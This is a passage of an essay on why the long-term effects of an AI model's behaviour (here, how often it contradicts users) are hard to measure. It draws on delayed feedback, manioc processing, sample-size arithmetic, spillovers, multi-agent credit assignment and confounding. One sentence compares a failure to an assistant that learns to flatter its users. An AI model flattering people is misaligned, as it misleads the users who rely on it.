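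The players also blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused. When asked afterwards to sketch customer demand, most of those who hadn't seen it drew a large rise followed by a fall, and some refused to believe the real figures. A learner that makes this mistake will try to forecast customer demand better, which does little to improve its ordering.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran similar games in which everyone knew the range of possible demand and how likely each level was. The swings persisted, so surprise at the jump in demand doesn't fully explain them. Practice doesn't reliably cure the problem either. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people managed a simulated market repeatedly. Their average results improved, but they gained little insight into how the market worked, and complex feedback hurt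 them as much as before.

*Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) is one of the studies of delay in other simulation games, and many of these studies found that delay made people perform worse. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes a simulated service firm in which longer delays pushed people towards strategies with quick returns, even when other strategies were far better in the long run. Noise mattered much less, and it hurt learning only when delays were short. Those players never found the better strategy, which is a different failure from overshooting and closer to that of an assistant that learns to flatter its users.

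### A target that moves

Keeping track of outstanding orders works well in the beer game because every case ordered eventually arrives. To do the same, the assistant's developers would need to know how much each of their changes had altered people's lives, which they were waiting ten years to learn. They would also need the best setting not to change in the meantime.

Suppose instead that the best setting rises by half a point a year, perhaps because users become better at checking what the assistant tells them. If the developers correct 5 percent of the old error each year, the assistant ends up 10 points behind the best setting, which is as large as the error they started with. At that distance, the yearly correction is half a point, just enough to keep up. The delay calls for small corrections, but small corrections leave a large error when the best setting keeps moving.

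Careful accounts reduce the gap without closing it. Each result tells the developers where the best setting was ten years ago. By the time the following year's version uses that result, the information is eleven years old, so the assistant trails by 5.5 points. The developers could extrapolate the trend, but then they are relying on a forecast of the next eleven years, and the trend may turn. (What users want may also change, which raises a separate problem about the standard of evaluation.)

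The assistant that acted has meanwhile been replaced, which makes its results hard to interpret. Online platforms already have this difficulty in experiments much shorter than ten years. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop of industry and university experts that many long experiments test a treatment that keeps changing. One group of users keeps the old version of a service while the other gets a new version that engineers keep improving, so the final difference between the groups is the effect of the whole series of versions. Some algorithms change even without engineers' work because they keep learning from new data.

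Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating each person's outcome as the product of a sequence of treatments. If developers choose between two versions of the assistant every year, there are 1,024 possible ten-year sequences, and each user lives through only one. They leave open how to find the long-run effect of the final version, or of one refinement along the way. Developers could get a cleaner answer by freezing a version for a decade, but they would have to withhold ten years of improvements from its users, and the answer would apply to a system that almost nobody else still used.

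### How people learned to process manioc

People do seem to have learned from slow and hidden effects in at least one case, that of bitter manioc, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a central example in *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter manioc, a root crop also known as cassava, releases cyanide. Eating it badly processed can make a person sick at once, but smaller amounts of cyanide do their damage over years. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* explains that manioc that tastes fine can still cause this slow poisoning, which researchers have linked to goitres, developmental disorders and paralysis of the legs.

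The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil bitter manioc roots, then let them stand for two days before eating them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work, according to Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*. Societies in the Americas that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, adds that few of the people who follow the practice have ever seen the poisoning, because nobody skips it.

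A woman who skipped the last steps would save hours of work, and her family would seem well for years. If someone later had trouble walking, she would have little reason to suspect a change she had made years earlier. Learning from her own experience would probably lead her to drop the steps that protect her children.

On Henrich's account, selection can preserve these steps without anyone tracing their effects. Families and villages process manioc in slightly different ways. Over generations, those with safer methods stay healthier, raise more surviving children and attract more imitators, who copy the whole routine, including steps whose purpose nobody knows. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* argues more generally that a population of people with fairly weak individual intelligence can produce something no single genius could, by inventing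 and selecting practices over generations. It also cites manioc processing as a practice that has to persist despite individual intelligence.

This process avoids overshooting because it compares different practices side by side instead of pushing a single setting up and down in response to old errors. It can also advance by small steps. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* models the possible routines as combinations of peeling, grating, soaking and cooking, where each method removes a share of the remaining cyanide. If this model is roughly right, a group can become a little safer with each step it adds.

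Critics doubt that blind copying explains so much. The Cognition and Culture article points out that the steps up to and including boiling noticeably reduce the manioc's bitterness and stop it from causing immediate, violent sickness, so people could have discovered them by tasting and experimenting. I find this objection persuasive for the early steps, where the immediate effects happen to favor the same practice as the long-term ones. It leaves less for selection to explain, but the later steps still protect people from amounts of cyanide they cannot taste.

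The history of manioc in Africa shows how slowly a correction can spread. Collins, in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, recounts that the Portuguese took the plant from South America to West Africa without the methods for processing it. Hundreds of years of cyanide poisoning followed, and the problem persists. Some African groups have developed ways to remove the cyanide, but these are spreading only slowly. *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia* links long exposure to neurological conditions including konzo and tropical ataxic neuropathy.

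Selection of this kind needs many groups that do things differently. A slightly safer routine may save a few lives in a village over a generation, while a drought or a war can kill far more people, so the benefit shows only across many villages and generations. The groups also have to copy their routines faithfully, or a good one will disappear before its benefits can help it spread. And a good routine has to keep working for centuries, as the steps that remove cyanide from manioc have for a thousand years.

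An assistant with 100 million users meets none of these conditions by default. Most users get the same version, and developers replace it long before anyone knows its ten-year effects. The developers could instead give different communities different assistants and leave each one unchanged for a generation. Some communities would then live with a harmful assistant for decades, and the winning version would suit the world of a generation earlier.

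## Effects spread thinly over many people

Suppose the developers could see today how satisfied each user will be in ten years. They would still struggle to learn whether the assistant should contradict people more, because the change shifts each user's satisfaction by only 0.01 standard deviations. If more contradiction helps, a random user who gets it will be more satisfied than a random user who doesn't only about 50.3 percent of the time. Users can't feel a difference that small, but it adds up across 100 million of them, so it matters a good deal whether the developers are right about the change helping or hurting.

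### How many people an experiment needs

The usual way to find a small effect is to average over many people. The developers would assign users at random to two groups, make the assistant contradict one group more, and compare average scores. Chance alone will make the averages differ a little, because one group will happen to contain more people who divorce or win promotions. The typical size of this difference, the *standard error*, is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores and n is the number of people in each group.

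A common rule gives the n needed to detect an effect of size δ:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, derive the 16 from two conventions. The first is a *significance level* of 5 percent, which means that an experiment on a change that does nothing should report an effect only one time in twenty. To meet this level, a difference counts as an effect only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The second is a *power* of 80 percent, the chance that the experiment detects a real effect of size δ. This requires δ to be 0.84 standard errors above the first threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16, times σ²/δ².

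In the example, σ is 1 and δ is 0.01, so each group needs 16/0.0001 = 160,000 people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists call small, takes only 400 people per group, because the number needed quadruples each time the effect is halved.

The developers might accept less certainty than a scientist would, because they only have to choose between two settings and could adopt whichever did better. With 40,000 people per group, they would pick the wrong one about 8 percent of the time, and with 10,000, about 24 percent.

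Small experiments also overstate the effects they detect. With 10,000 people per group, a result is significant at the 5 percent level only if it is at least 2.8 times as large as the true effect. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) followed up a marketing study of 919 visits in which rounding the corners of items on a web page seemed to raise clicks by 55 percent. Three new experiments, each with about two million users or more, found differences of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 percent, none significant. If the true effect were 2 percent, an experiment of the original size that found a significant increase would overstate it by a factor of about 28 on average.

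Chance would make it hard to pick the best of a thousand versions of the assistant by trying each on 100,000 users. Even if all the versions were equally good, the luckiest would score about 0.01 standard deviations above the average, which is as large as the effect the developers are looking for. A second trial on new users would show which versions had only been lucky, but it would take another decade if the outcomes are measured after ten years.

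The developers also can't enlarge the sample by counting conversations instead of people, because a user who has had 3,000 conversations still has only one life satisfaction score. Even when companies record an outcome at every visit, one person's visits resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues describe an online experiment that seemed to need one week when they treated visits as independent, but four weeks when they accounted for this resemblance.

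### The returns to advertising

Advertisers face a similar but easier problem, since their outcome arrives within weeks and is measured in dollars. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median one reached over a million people.

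In their typical retail campaign, the firm spends 14 cents per customer and keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit. To earn a 25 percent return, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales are $7, but the standard deviation is $75 because people buy rarely and spend a lot when they do. The 35-cent effect is therefore 0.0047 standard deviations, about half the size of the assistant's, and the ads account for about five millionths of the variation in sales. By the rule above, each group needs roughly 735,000 people.

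Only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to tell reliably whether the ads had any effect. Three could distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, but none could distinguish a 10 percent return, which would have required the median retail experiment to be 61 times larger. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that an informative experiment can easily require more than ten million person-weeks.

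Lewis and Rao also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising. They think this is because a firm that spends the wrong amount gets too little evidence to correct itself, and competition does little to drive it out of business. Their results may not hold for small firms or new products. But large firms have strong reasons to learn what advertising does. If weak feedback has led them to spend such different amounts, an AI's values could also stay wrong for a long time without anyone noticing.

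### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers have also run very large experiments on well-being. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American presidential election. They offered $150 to a random 27 percent to stay off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards they asked participants how much of the time they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

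People assigned to leave Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the others on an index of the three answers. For Instagram the difference was 0.041, which was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. According to a review they cite, psychological treatments improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

The Facebook experiment had about twenty times as many participants as the largest earlier experiment of this kind. But by the rule above, adapted to unequal groups, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.045 standard deviations or more. To detect an effect of 0.01, it would have needed around 400,000 participants. Giving up Facebook for weeks also changes most users' lives more than talking to a slightly more argumentative assistant does.

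The experiments measured what happens when one person leaves a platform and nearly everyone she knows stays. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effect could differ if many users left at once. Someone who leaves alone may miss invitations that her friends still post there, but if her friends left too, they would have to find another way to invite one another. The same caution applies to a companion paper, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), which found that staying off the platforms had little or no effect on people's political views. If social media change politics by changing how candidates and newspapers behave, the change also reaches people who have logged off, and comparing them with people who stayed on will miss it.

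### When the effect reaches the comparison group

An effect on people outside the treated group is called a *spillover*. Suppose a share p of the population gets the more argumentative assistant. Each person who gets it gains d directly. Everyone, with or without it, also gains s × p from living among people who have it. The two groups' average scores are then

with the change: baseline + d + sp
without it: baseline + sp

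The experiment subtracts the control group's average outcome from the treated group's. The spillover, s, affects both groups equally, so it cancels and leaves only the direct effect, d. Giving the change to everybody would move each person by d + s. If d is +0.01 and s is −0.02, the experiment will show a benefit however large it is, but giving the change to everybody will make each person 0.01 worse off.

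An experiment could overstate the assistant's benefit if the assistant improves people's job applications by pointing out their weak spots. While few people have it, they get good jobs ahead of others, but once everyone has it, they all work harder on their applications for the same number of jobs. Spillovers can also be good, and the experiment then understates the benefit. For example, a user might pass a correction on to her husband.

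Researchers can limit this problem by assigning whole communities, such as villages or schools, to one group or the other. Spillovers within a community then count as part of the effect. The price is a larger sample, because neighbours share employers, schools and weather, so a thousand people from one town provide less information than a thousand from all over the country. The *intracluster correlation*, ρ (rho), measures the resemblance. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between communities. With m people per community, researchers must multiply the sample by the *design effect*:

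1 + (m − 1)ρ

With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01 within them, the design effect is 10.99, so the required sample rises from 160,000 to about 1.76 million people per group.

| People per community | Design effect | People needed per group | Communities needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 318,000 | 3,184 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 1.76 million | 1,759 |
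| 10,000 | 100.99 | 16.2 million | 1,616 |
| 50,000 | 500.99 | 80.2 million | 1,604 |

The last column never falls to 1,600. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, show that however many people each community contains, the number of communities per group must exceed nρ, where n is the number of people each group would need without clustering and ρ is the correlation between people in the same community. Their example is a breastfeeding trial in the English West Midlands with 40 teams of midwives, 20 per group. To detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40 to 50 percent, the trial would need 385 women per group without clustering. With a correlation of 0.005, 22 women per team are enough. With a correlation of 0.07, which similar trials have also found, each group would need at least 27 teams (385 × 0.07 = 26.95), so 20 would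 be too few regardless of the number of women per team.

The assistant's 100 million users would be enough for communities of up to about 31,000 people. This assumes a correlation of 0.01, the low end of the 0.01 to 0.10 range that *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives for teaching programmes and clinical sites. The developers could reduce the correlation by adjusting for how satisfied each community was beforehand. They would also have to find communities whose members rarely affect outsiders, which is hard when people spend much of their time online.

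### Cash in Kenya

An experiment in rural Kenya shows how much a comparison between neighbours can miss. The charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages, which added over 15 percent to the local economy in the peak year. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, randomly assigned clusters of villages to high or low intensity, then randomly picked two-thirds of the villages in high-intensity clusters and one-third in low-intensity clusters to receive the money. This let them measure how households fared when more money arrived nearby, whether or not those households received any.

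Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more because of the programme. Recipients' spending had risen by roughly as much, although they had probably gained more at first. A study that compared the two groups at that point could have concluded that the payments had almost no effect. Recipients had spent the money at local businesses, whose owners and workers then earned more. The local economy grew by about $2.50 for each dollar paid out, and prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average.

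Comparing whole villages would not have been enough either. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, and businesses' gains depended largely on how much money had reached the surrounding area.

Even this design did not test the effects of a national programme. The payments came to less than 0.1 percent of Kenya's economy, and donors outside the area paid for them. A national programme would need taxes or borrowing and could change interest rates and the exchange rate. Egger and colleagues suggest that prices barely rose because many shops and mills had spare capacity, with fewer than two customers an hour on average. A larger programme might use up that capacity, and prices could then rise for everyone.

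The assistant could affect norms and institutions in this way. If only a few people get used to an assistant that contradicts them, the only effect may be that their friends find them annoying. If nearly everyone does, people may learn to take disagreement better, or they may stop trusting their doctors, and schools and courts may change how they work. A trial in a tenth of all communities might show none of these wider effects. Once everyone has the new assistant, the developers can only compare the present with the past, when many other things were different too.

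They could give the change to a different share of people in each place, as in Kenya, and extrapolate to 100 percent. This works if the effect grows steadily with the share. If a norm changes only once most people have changed, trials at lower shares won't reveal it.

### One reward for many agents

Engineers face the same problem when they train a team of AI agents on a single reward for the team's result. Every agent gets the same reward, whether its own action helped, hurt or made no difference. Suppose 100 agents each add independent noise of the same size to that reward. The other 99 together add about ten times as much noise as one agent, so an agent needs about a hundred times as many trials to learn from the team's reward as from its own contribution.

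Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, any method that learns from a shared reward needs a number of trials that grows almost in proportion to the number of agents. In their proof, each of n agents has one right and one wrong action, and the learner sees only what fraction chose correctly. That fraction can take n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and the learner needs enough records to tell apart 2ⁿ possible combinations of right actions. For 100,000 traffic lights that get one shared score a day, their formula requires at least about 2,800 days. If the learner instead sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials can grow with only the logarithm of n, provided that each agent directly affects few others.

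For the assistant, a user's own life satisfaction is like the individual reward, and the national average is like the shared one. Individual surveys are much more informative than the national average, as long as the effects are limited to the user and a few people around her.

Another solution is to work out what each agent added. The *difference reward*, which Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 1999, is

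D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is everything the agents did, G is the team's result, and "without i" means that agent i had not acted. Noise unrelated to agent i appears in both terms and cancels. The second term doesn't depend on agent i's choice, so any choice that raises D_i raises G by the same amount.

To compute a difference reward, engineers have to know what the result would have been without the agent. They need either a formula for G or a simulator that they can restore to the same moment and rerun without the agent. With language models this can be fairly easy. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a "thinker" model that helps a "solver" model, and credits the thinker by comparing their joint result with what the solver achieves alone. Removing one agent can still give a misleading answer. If two advisers both warn a user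 about a fraud, removing either one doesn't change the result, so both get zero credit.

A *counterfactual baseline* compares the agent's action with the other actions it might have taken. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

credit of i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′) × Q(s, a with i doing a′)

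Q is the team's expected return in situation s after the joint action a, and π_i(a′) is the probability that agent i chooses a′. The sum averages Q over the actions agent i might have taken, with the others' actions held fixed. COMA, the standard method of this kind, trains a neural network called a critic to estimate Q, so it needs no extra simulations. However, it requires data on what all the other agents did, and the critic's estimates must be accurate even for actions that nobody took.

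A model can predict a team's return well and still badly misjudge what each agent contributed. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulated wildfire with eight firefighting agents, in which any moment can be rerun with the same random events. Agents trained on a shared reward ended with a burn score of 26.6 percent, where lower is better. Difference rewards from exact replays cut this to 20.9 percent, while a COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward. Four such critics predicted the team's return well, accounting for about 90 percent of its variation. Yet the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times the credit measured by replay, and they ranked the possible actions almost identically for ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Critics can make such errors and still predict the return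 because chance events affect a fire far more than one agent's choice does.

To measure how an assistant affects a user by contradicting her, we would have to compare her life with the one she would have had if it had contradicted her less, which we can't observe. A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect by using the untreated group to show what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment, but only if the treatment doesn't also affect the untreated group.

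### What a hundred million users can settle

A supporter of learning from long-term effects can reply that the developers of a widely used AI have the large samples that other researchers lack, which largely solves the problem of chance noise. With 50 million users in each group, they could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.0006 standard deviations, far below 0.01. Technology companies already run experiments routinely, and Kohavi and colleagues report that Microsoft alone runs 100,000 a year. The developers could also test many changes on the same people by randomising each one separately, provided the changes don't interact much. They could probably afford to collect the answers, too. Allcott and colleagues paid participants at least $20 for the final survey, and at $20 each, 320,000 responses would cost $6.4 million.

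Even 100 million users may be too few if the right behaviour varies from person to person, as in the earlier calculation with 1,024 kinds of user. The developers could pool similar kinds, but they would have to assume that the pooled users respond alike.

Adding users also helps less when the developers have to randomise whole communities. With 1,000 towns in each group and a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of people in the same town, they would need more towns to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.0125 standard deviations, even if every town had unlimited users.

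Adding more users would not correct for spillovers that affect both groups equally, or for confounders if the developers skipped randomisation and learned from ordinary use. An experiment on a billion individuals would still measure d, but the developers need d + s to decide on a general release. If the assistant affects people by changing a whole country's prices, norms or institutions, the relevant sample size is the number of countries, about 200, or just one if the effects cross borders freely.

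## Effects mixed with other causes

Experiments on hundreds of thousands of people are slow and expensive, so the assistant's developers might instead offer the more argumentative version as an option and, ten years later, compare the users who chose it with those who didn't. This comparison could mislead them, because people who choose to have a machine contradict them probably differ from people who don't, and those differences may also affect how satisfied they are with their lives. Having 100 million users would make the effect of chance very small, but it wouldn't remove these differences.

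### What a comparison measures

Let Y(1) be the satisfaction a user would report in ten years with the blunter version, and Y(0) what the same user would report without it. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, use this notation to review four decades of work on the problem. Each user reports only one of the two numbers, so the developers observe

observed difference = average Y(1) of choosers − average Y(0) of the others

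Adding and subtracting the choosers' average Y(0) splits this into two parts:

causal effect = average Y(1) of choosers − average Y(0) of choosers

bias = average Y(0) of choosers − average Y(0) of the others

The bias is the amount by which the groups would have differed anyway. Suppose the users who chose the blunter version were already 0.1 standard deviations more satisfied than other users, perhaps because secure people mind criticism less, and would have stayed that way. If the blunter version helps them by 0.01, the developers observe a difference of 0.11. If it hurts them by 0.01, the developers observe 0.09. The bias is ten times the effect, so in both cases the developers will conclude that bluntness helps.

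More data makes the developers surer of a wrong answer. With 160,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.007. With 50 million it is about ±0.0004, but the estimate still centres on 0.09 or 0.11. Sigerson and colleagues warn of the same problem in forecasts of long-run results, where a narrow confidence interval can leave out confounding altogether.

The usual remedy is to compare users who chose the blunter version with users of the same age, income, health and earlier satisfaction who did not. This works if the choice is as good as random among users who match on everything in the records. Statisticians call this assumption *unconfoundedness*, and no data can test it directly. Each kind of chooser must also have similar non-choosers to be compared with, a condition called *overlap*. In this example, if bluntness does harm, the developers must remove more than 90 percent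 of the bias to get the sign of the effect right.

### What a ten-year wait adds

In a randomised experiment, the other events of a decade affect both groups about equally and only add noise. When people choose for themselves whether to use the assistant, the groups can diverge for reasons unrelated to it. For example, if people who choose the assistant tend to work in occupations where pay is rising, their satisfaction might increase by 0.01 standard deviations a year relative to the other group. This difference would be as large as the assistant's effect after one year and ten times as large after ten. Matching the groups on initial satisfaction would not remove it.

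People also drop out, which can bias even a randomised experiment. Suppose 2 percent of the users with the blunter version stop answering surveys, and these users are half a standard deviation less satisfied than average. The average of those who remain rises by 0.01 standard deviations, so the version seems to do good because it drove unhappy people away. Keeping losses below 2 percent for ten years would be very hard. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormone pills or a placebo. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) report in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* that by the end of the trial, after less than six years on average, 3.3 percent of the women had stopped providing information. That is a low rate for a medical trial, but it would still be too high here if the losses differed between the groups.

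The groups may also end up with the same treatment, which researchers call *contamination*. In the hormone trial, 42 percent of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking their pills, while 10.7 percent of the placebo group had started hormones through their own doctors by the sixth year. The assistant's users could switch to a competitor, and competitors could copy whatever seemed to work. If this halves the difference between the groups from 0.01 to 0.005, the experiment needs four times as many people, or 640,000 per group.

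Analysing only the people who kept to their assigned treatment is meant to restore the contrast between treatment groups, but it can also bring back the confounding that randomisation removed. When Manson and colleagues stopped counting women soon after they left their assigned treatment, the estimated increase in the risk of heart disease rose from 24 to 50 percent. They advise caution about the higher figure, because it is right only if women stopped or switched for reasons unrelated to that risk, and a woman who feels unwell may well stop taking a pill.

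### LaLonde's test

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested statistical adjustment on a question that an experiment had already answered. The National Supported Work programme provided up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts and ex-offenders, and chose participants at random. Imbens and Xu report that, in the experimental data, training raised men's 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the randomised control group with men from two national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have to.

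The men in the surveys had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, while the trainees had averaged $3,000. LaLonde adjusted for such differences with the standard methods of the time. Many of the estimates were large and negative, as if training had lowered the men's earnings. They also varied widely, and checking how well each model fitted the data did little to show which one to trust.

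Later methods did better, but not in every comparison. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, and compared trainees only with survey men whose records suggested they had been about as likely to be in the programme. Their estimates came close to the experimental result for that subset, $1,794. Imbens and Xu reanalysed the same data with ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning. Once Imbens and Xu had discarded people with no counterpart in the other group, the methods mostly agreed with one another. They also agreed with the experiment when one survey was used, but with the other survey every method gave a negative effect where the experiment gave a gain of $306, although these samples were too small to rule out chance.

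Even the agreement may have been partly luck. Imbens and Xu ran a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there cannot be one. They used the same methods to estimate how the training had affected earnings in 1975, before it began, and every method gave a large loss. The trainees must have differed from the survey men in some way that the remaining records did not capture. Only the experiment could show that the estimates for 1978 were still about right.

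The assistant's developers could run a placebo test on satisfaction scores from before users chose a version. The test would easily detect a bias of 0.1, but it is much less useful for showing that the remaining bias is well below 0.01, and it cannot detect causes that begin to separate the groups only later. A long record of earlier scores still helps. Imbens and Xu found that a study of Massachusetts lottery players passed its placebo tests, and they credit this partly to six years of earnings records from before the players won.

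### Hormones and heart disease

Before the Women's Health Initiative trial, observational studies had suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease. The trial found about 24 percent more, with 39 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 per 10,000 on the placebo. The increase might have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out anything like the protection the earlier studies had suggested.

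A common explanation for the conflicting results, that healthier and richer women were more likely to take hormones, may be incomplete. *Probing the Pre-diagnostic Phase of Parkinson's Disease in Population-Based Studies* reports that the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed a large observational study as though it were the trial. They found that differences in the time since menopause and the length of follow-up could largely explain the conflict. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* reports that researchers often blame the way the older studies compared periods of hormone use with periods of non-use.

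In the trial, the increase in risk was greatest in the first year, at 81 percent. Many women taking hormones at any given time started years ago and have already come through that first year, so comparing them with non-users misses much of the harm. The developers would make the same mistake if they surveyed people who had used the blunter assistant for years and left out those who had tried it, hated it and switched back.

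Researchers now try to avoid such errors through *target trial emulation*. They first describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, then follow its design as closely as possible when analysing existing records. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* attributes many old conflicts between observational studies and trials to design flaws that this approach can prevent.

The approach has a respectable record with medicines. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the real trials they imitated. In 79 percent of the pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance could explain. This rose to 87 percent among the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial most closely. The test is lenient, because two very imprecise results will nearly always pass it. Agreement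 was worse for treatments that took time to work, although there were only eight such pairs. Wang and colleagues also excluded behavioural, educational and policy interventions, which resemble advice from an AI more than medicines do, because such interventions are hard to standardise and measure.

### Advertisements on Pandora

An experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, comes closer to the assistant's situation because the company had millions of users and detailed records of what they did. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which covered nearly 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to different numbers of audio ads and kept each listener in the same group for 21 months. For every extra ad per hour, people listened 2.1 percent less in the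 final month.

Goli and colleagues then tried to find the same effect without the experiment. They looked at the 18 million listeners on Pandora's normal service, some of whom heard more ads because advertisers were keener to reach them.

| Method | Estimated change in listening per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and past behaviour | −6.3% |
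| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for each age group and region | −11.5% |
| Changes in each listener's ads and listening over time | −6.6% |

Every observational method exaggerated the effect, and the more sophisticated methods exaggerated it more. Goli and colleagues think one reason is that listening time also affected how many ads people heard per hour. Advertisers limit how often one person may hear the same ad, so people who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them and hear fewer per hour. This makes it look as if hearing fewer ads causes people to listen more. Adjusting for age and postcode may also have removed some of the harmless variation in ads, so that a larger share of the remaining variation was misleading. Nobody could have told from the observational data alone whether an adjustment had reduced or increased the bias.

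The observational methods got the sign wrong for the effect of ads on paid subscriptions, which remove the ads. In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a subscription by about 0.14 percentage points. The simple observational comparison showed a fall of 0.10 points, and after adjustment the estimated fall was as large as the true rise. With 18 million listeners, these estimates were dozens of standard errors from zero, so the wrong answer looked certain. It was also plausible, because ads might put listeners off before they grow attached enough to pay.

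In its experiment, Pandora meant to give the group with the most ads four times as many per hour as the group with the fewest, but the first group heard only 84 percent more, partly because the company often had no suitable ad to play and partly because listeners on its website were outside the experiment. Only about 14 million of the listeners were still active in the final month, but Pandora could count the rest as listening for zero hours. The assistant's developers can't assign a zero to people who stop using the assistant, because those people still have some level of satisfaction with their lives.

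### When an AI can randomise its own actions

A reinforcement learner chooses its own actions, so it can avoid confounding in a way that was not possible with LaLonde's survey data. If the assistant picks at random which users get the blunter version, nothing about the users can influence the choice, and the bias in the formula averages to zero.

The probabilities don't have to be equal. The assistant may contradict confident users more often than timid ones, as long as every user has some chance of getting either version and the developers record that chance. They can then estimate how satisfied all users would be with version a:

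average under a = (1/n) × sum of Y/p(a) over the users who got a

Here n is the number of all users, and p(a) is the chance that a particular user had of getting version a. A user who had a one in ten chance of getting version a, and got it, counts ten times, to also represent nine similar users who didn't. Researchers also use this weighting on observational data, but they have to estimate the probabilities from incomplete records, whereas the developers can set them.

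A confounder has to influence the action, and a program's actions depend only on its inputs and its random numbers. Developers who keep all of those inputs can therefore adjust for every possible confounder. Confounding is seldom a problem for game-playing programs because the learner acts on the position it sees, and the record includes that position.

Each user's randomly assigned version has to stay the same for as long as the effect takes to build up, as it did at Pandora. An assistant might instead choose at random in each conversation whether to be blunt, with equal chances. If each user had 3,000 conversations over the decade, about 95 percent of users would have between 1,445 and 1,555 blunt ones, so everybody would receive nearly the same treatment. If the effects of conversations simply add up, the developers would then need 3,000 times as many users as they would if they kept each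 user on one version, or nearly a billion.

Randomising its own actions doesn't help an AI that learns from records of what people decided. Suppose developers train an AI on notes from human counsellors, and that contradicting a client always lowers their later satisfaction by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Half the clients are robust and would score 7 if they weren't contradicted. The other half are fragile and would score 5. The counsellors can tell which clients are fragile from their manner, which the notes don't mention. They contradict 90 percent of the robust clients and 10 percent of the fragile ones.

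The clients whom the counsellors contradicted report an average satisfaction of 6.3, and the others report 5.2. A system that learns from these notes will estimate that contradiction raises satisfaction by 1.1 points, and it will start contradicting fragile people. More notes from the same counsellors would not correct this error. Medical records have the same weakness. *Endocrine therapies and mortality risk in postmenopausal women with breast cancer* warns that confounding can remain a major problem even when an observational study matches a trial's design perfectly, because doctors chose the treatments in ordinary care.

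The same can happen with an AI's own records if they leave out something that shaped its actions. An earlier version may have seen a user's whole history while its successor trains only on the latest conversation, or human staff may have stepped in without recording it. The assistant can also randomise which users it contradicts, but it can't randomise who listens. People who take criticism seriously may differ in other ways from people who ignore it, so developers can't learn much about the effect of taking criticism seriously by comparing the two groups.

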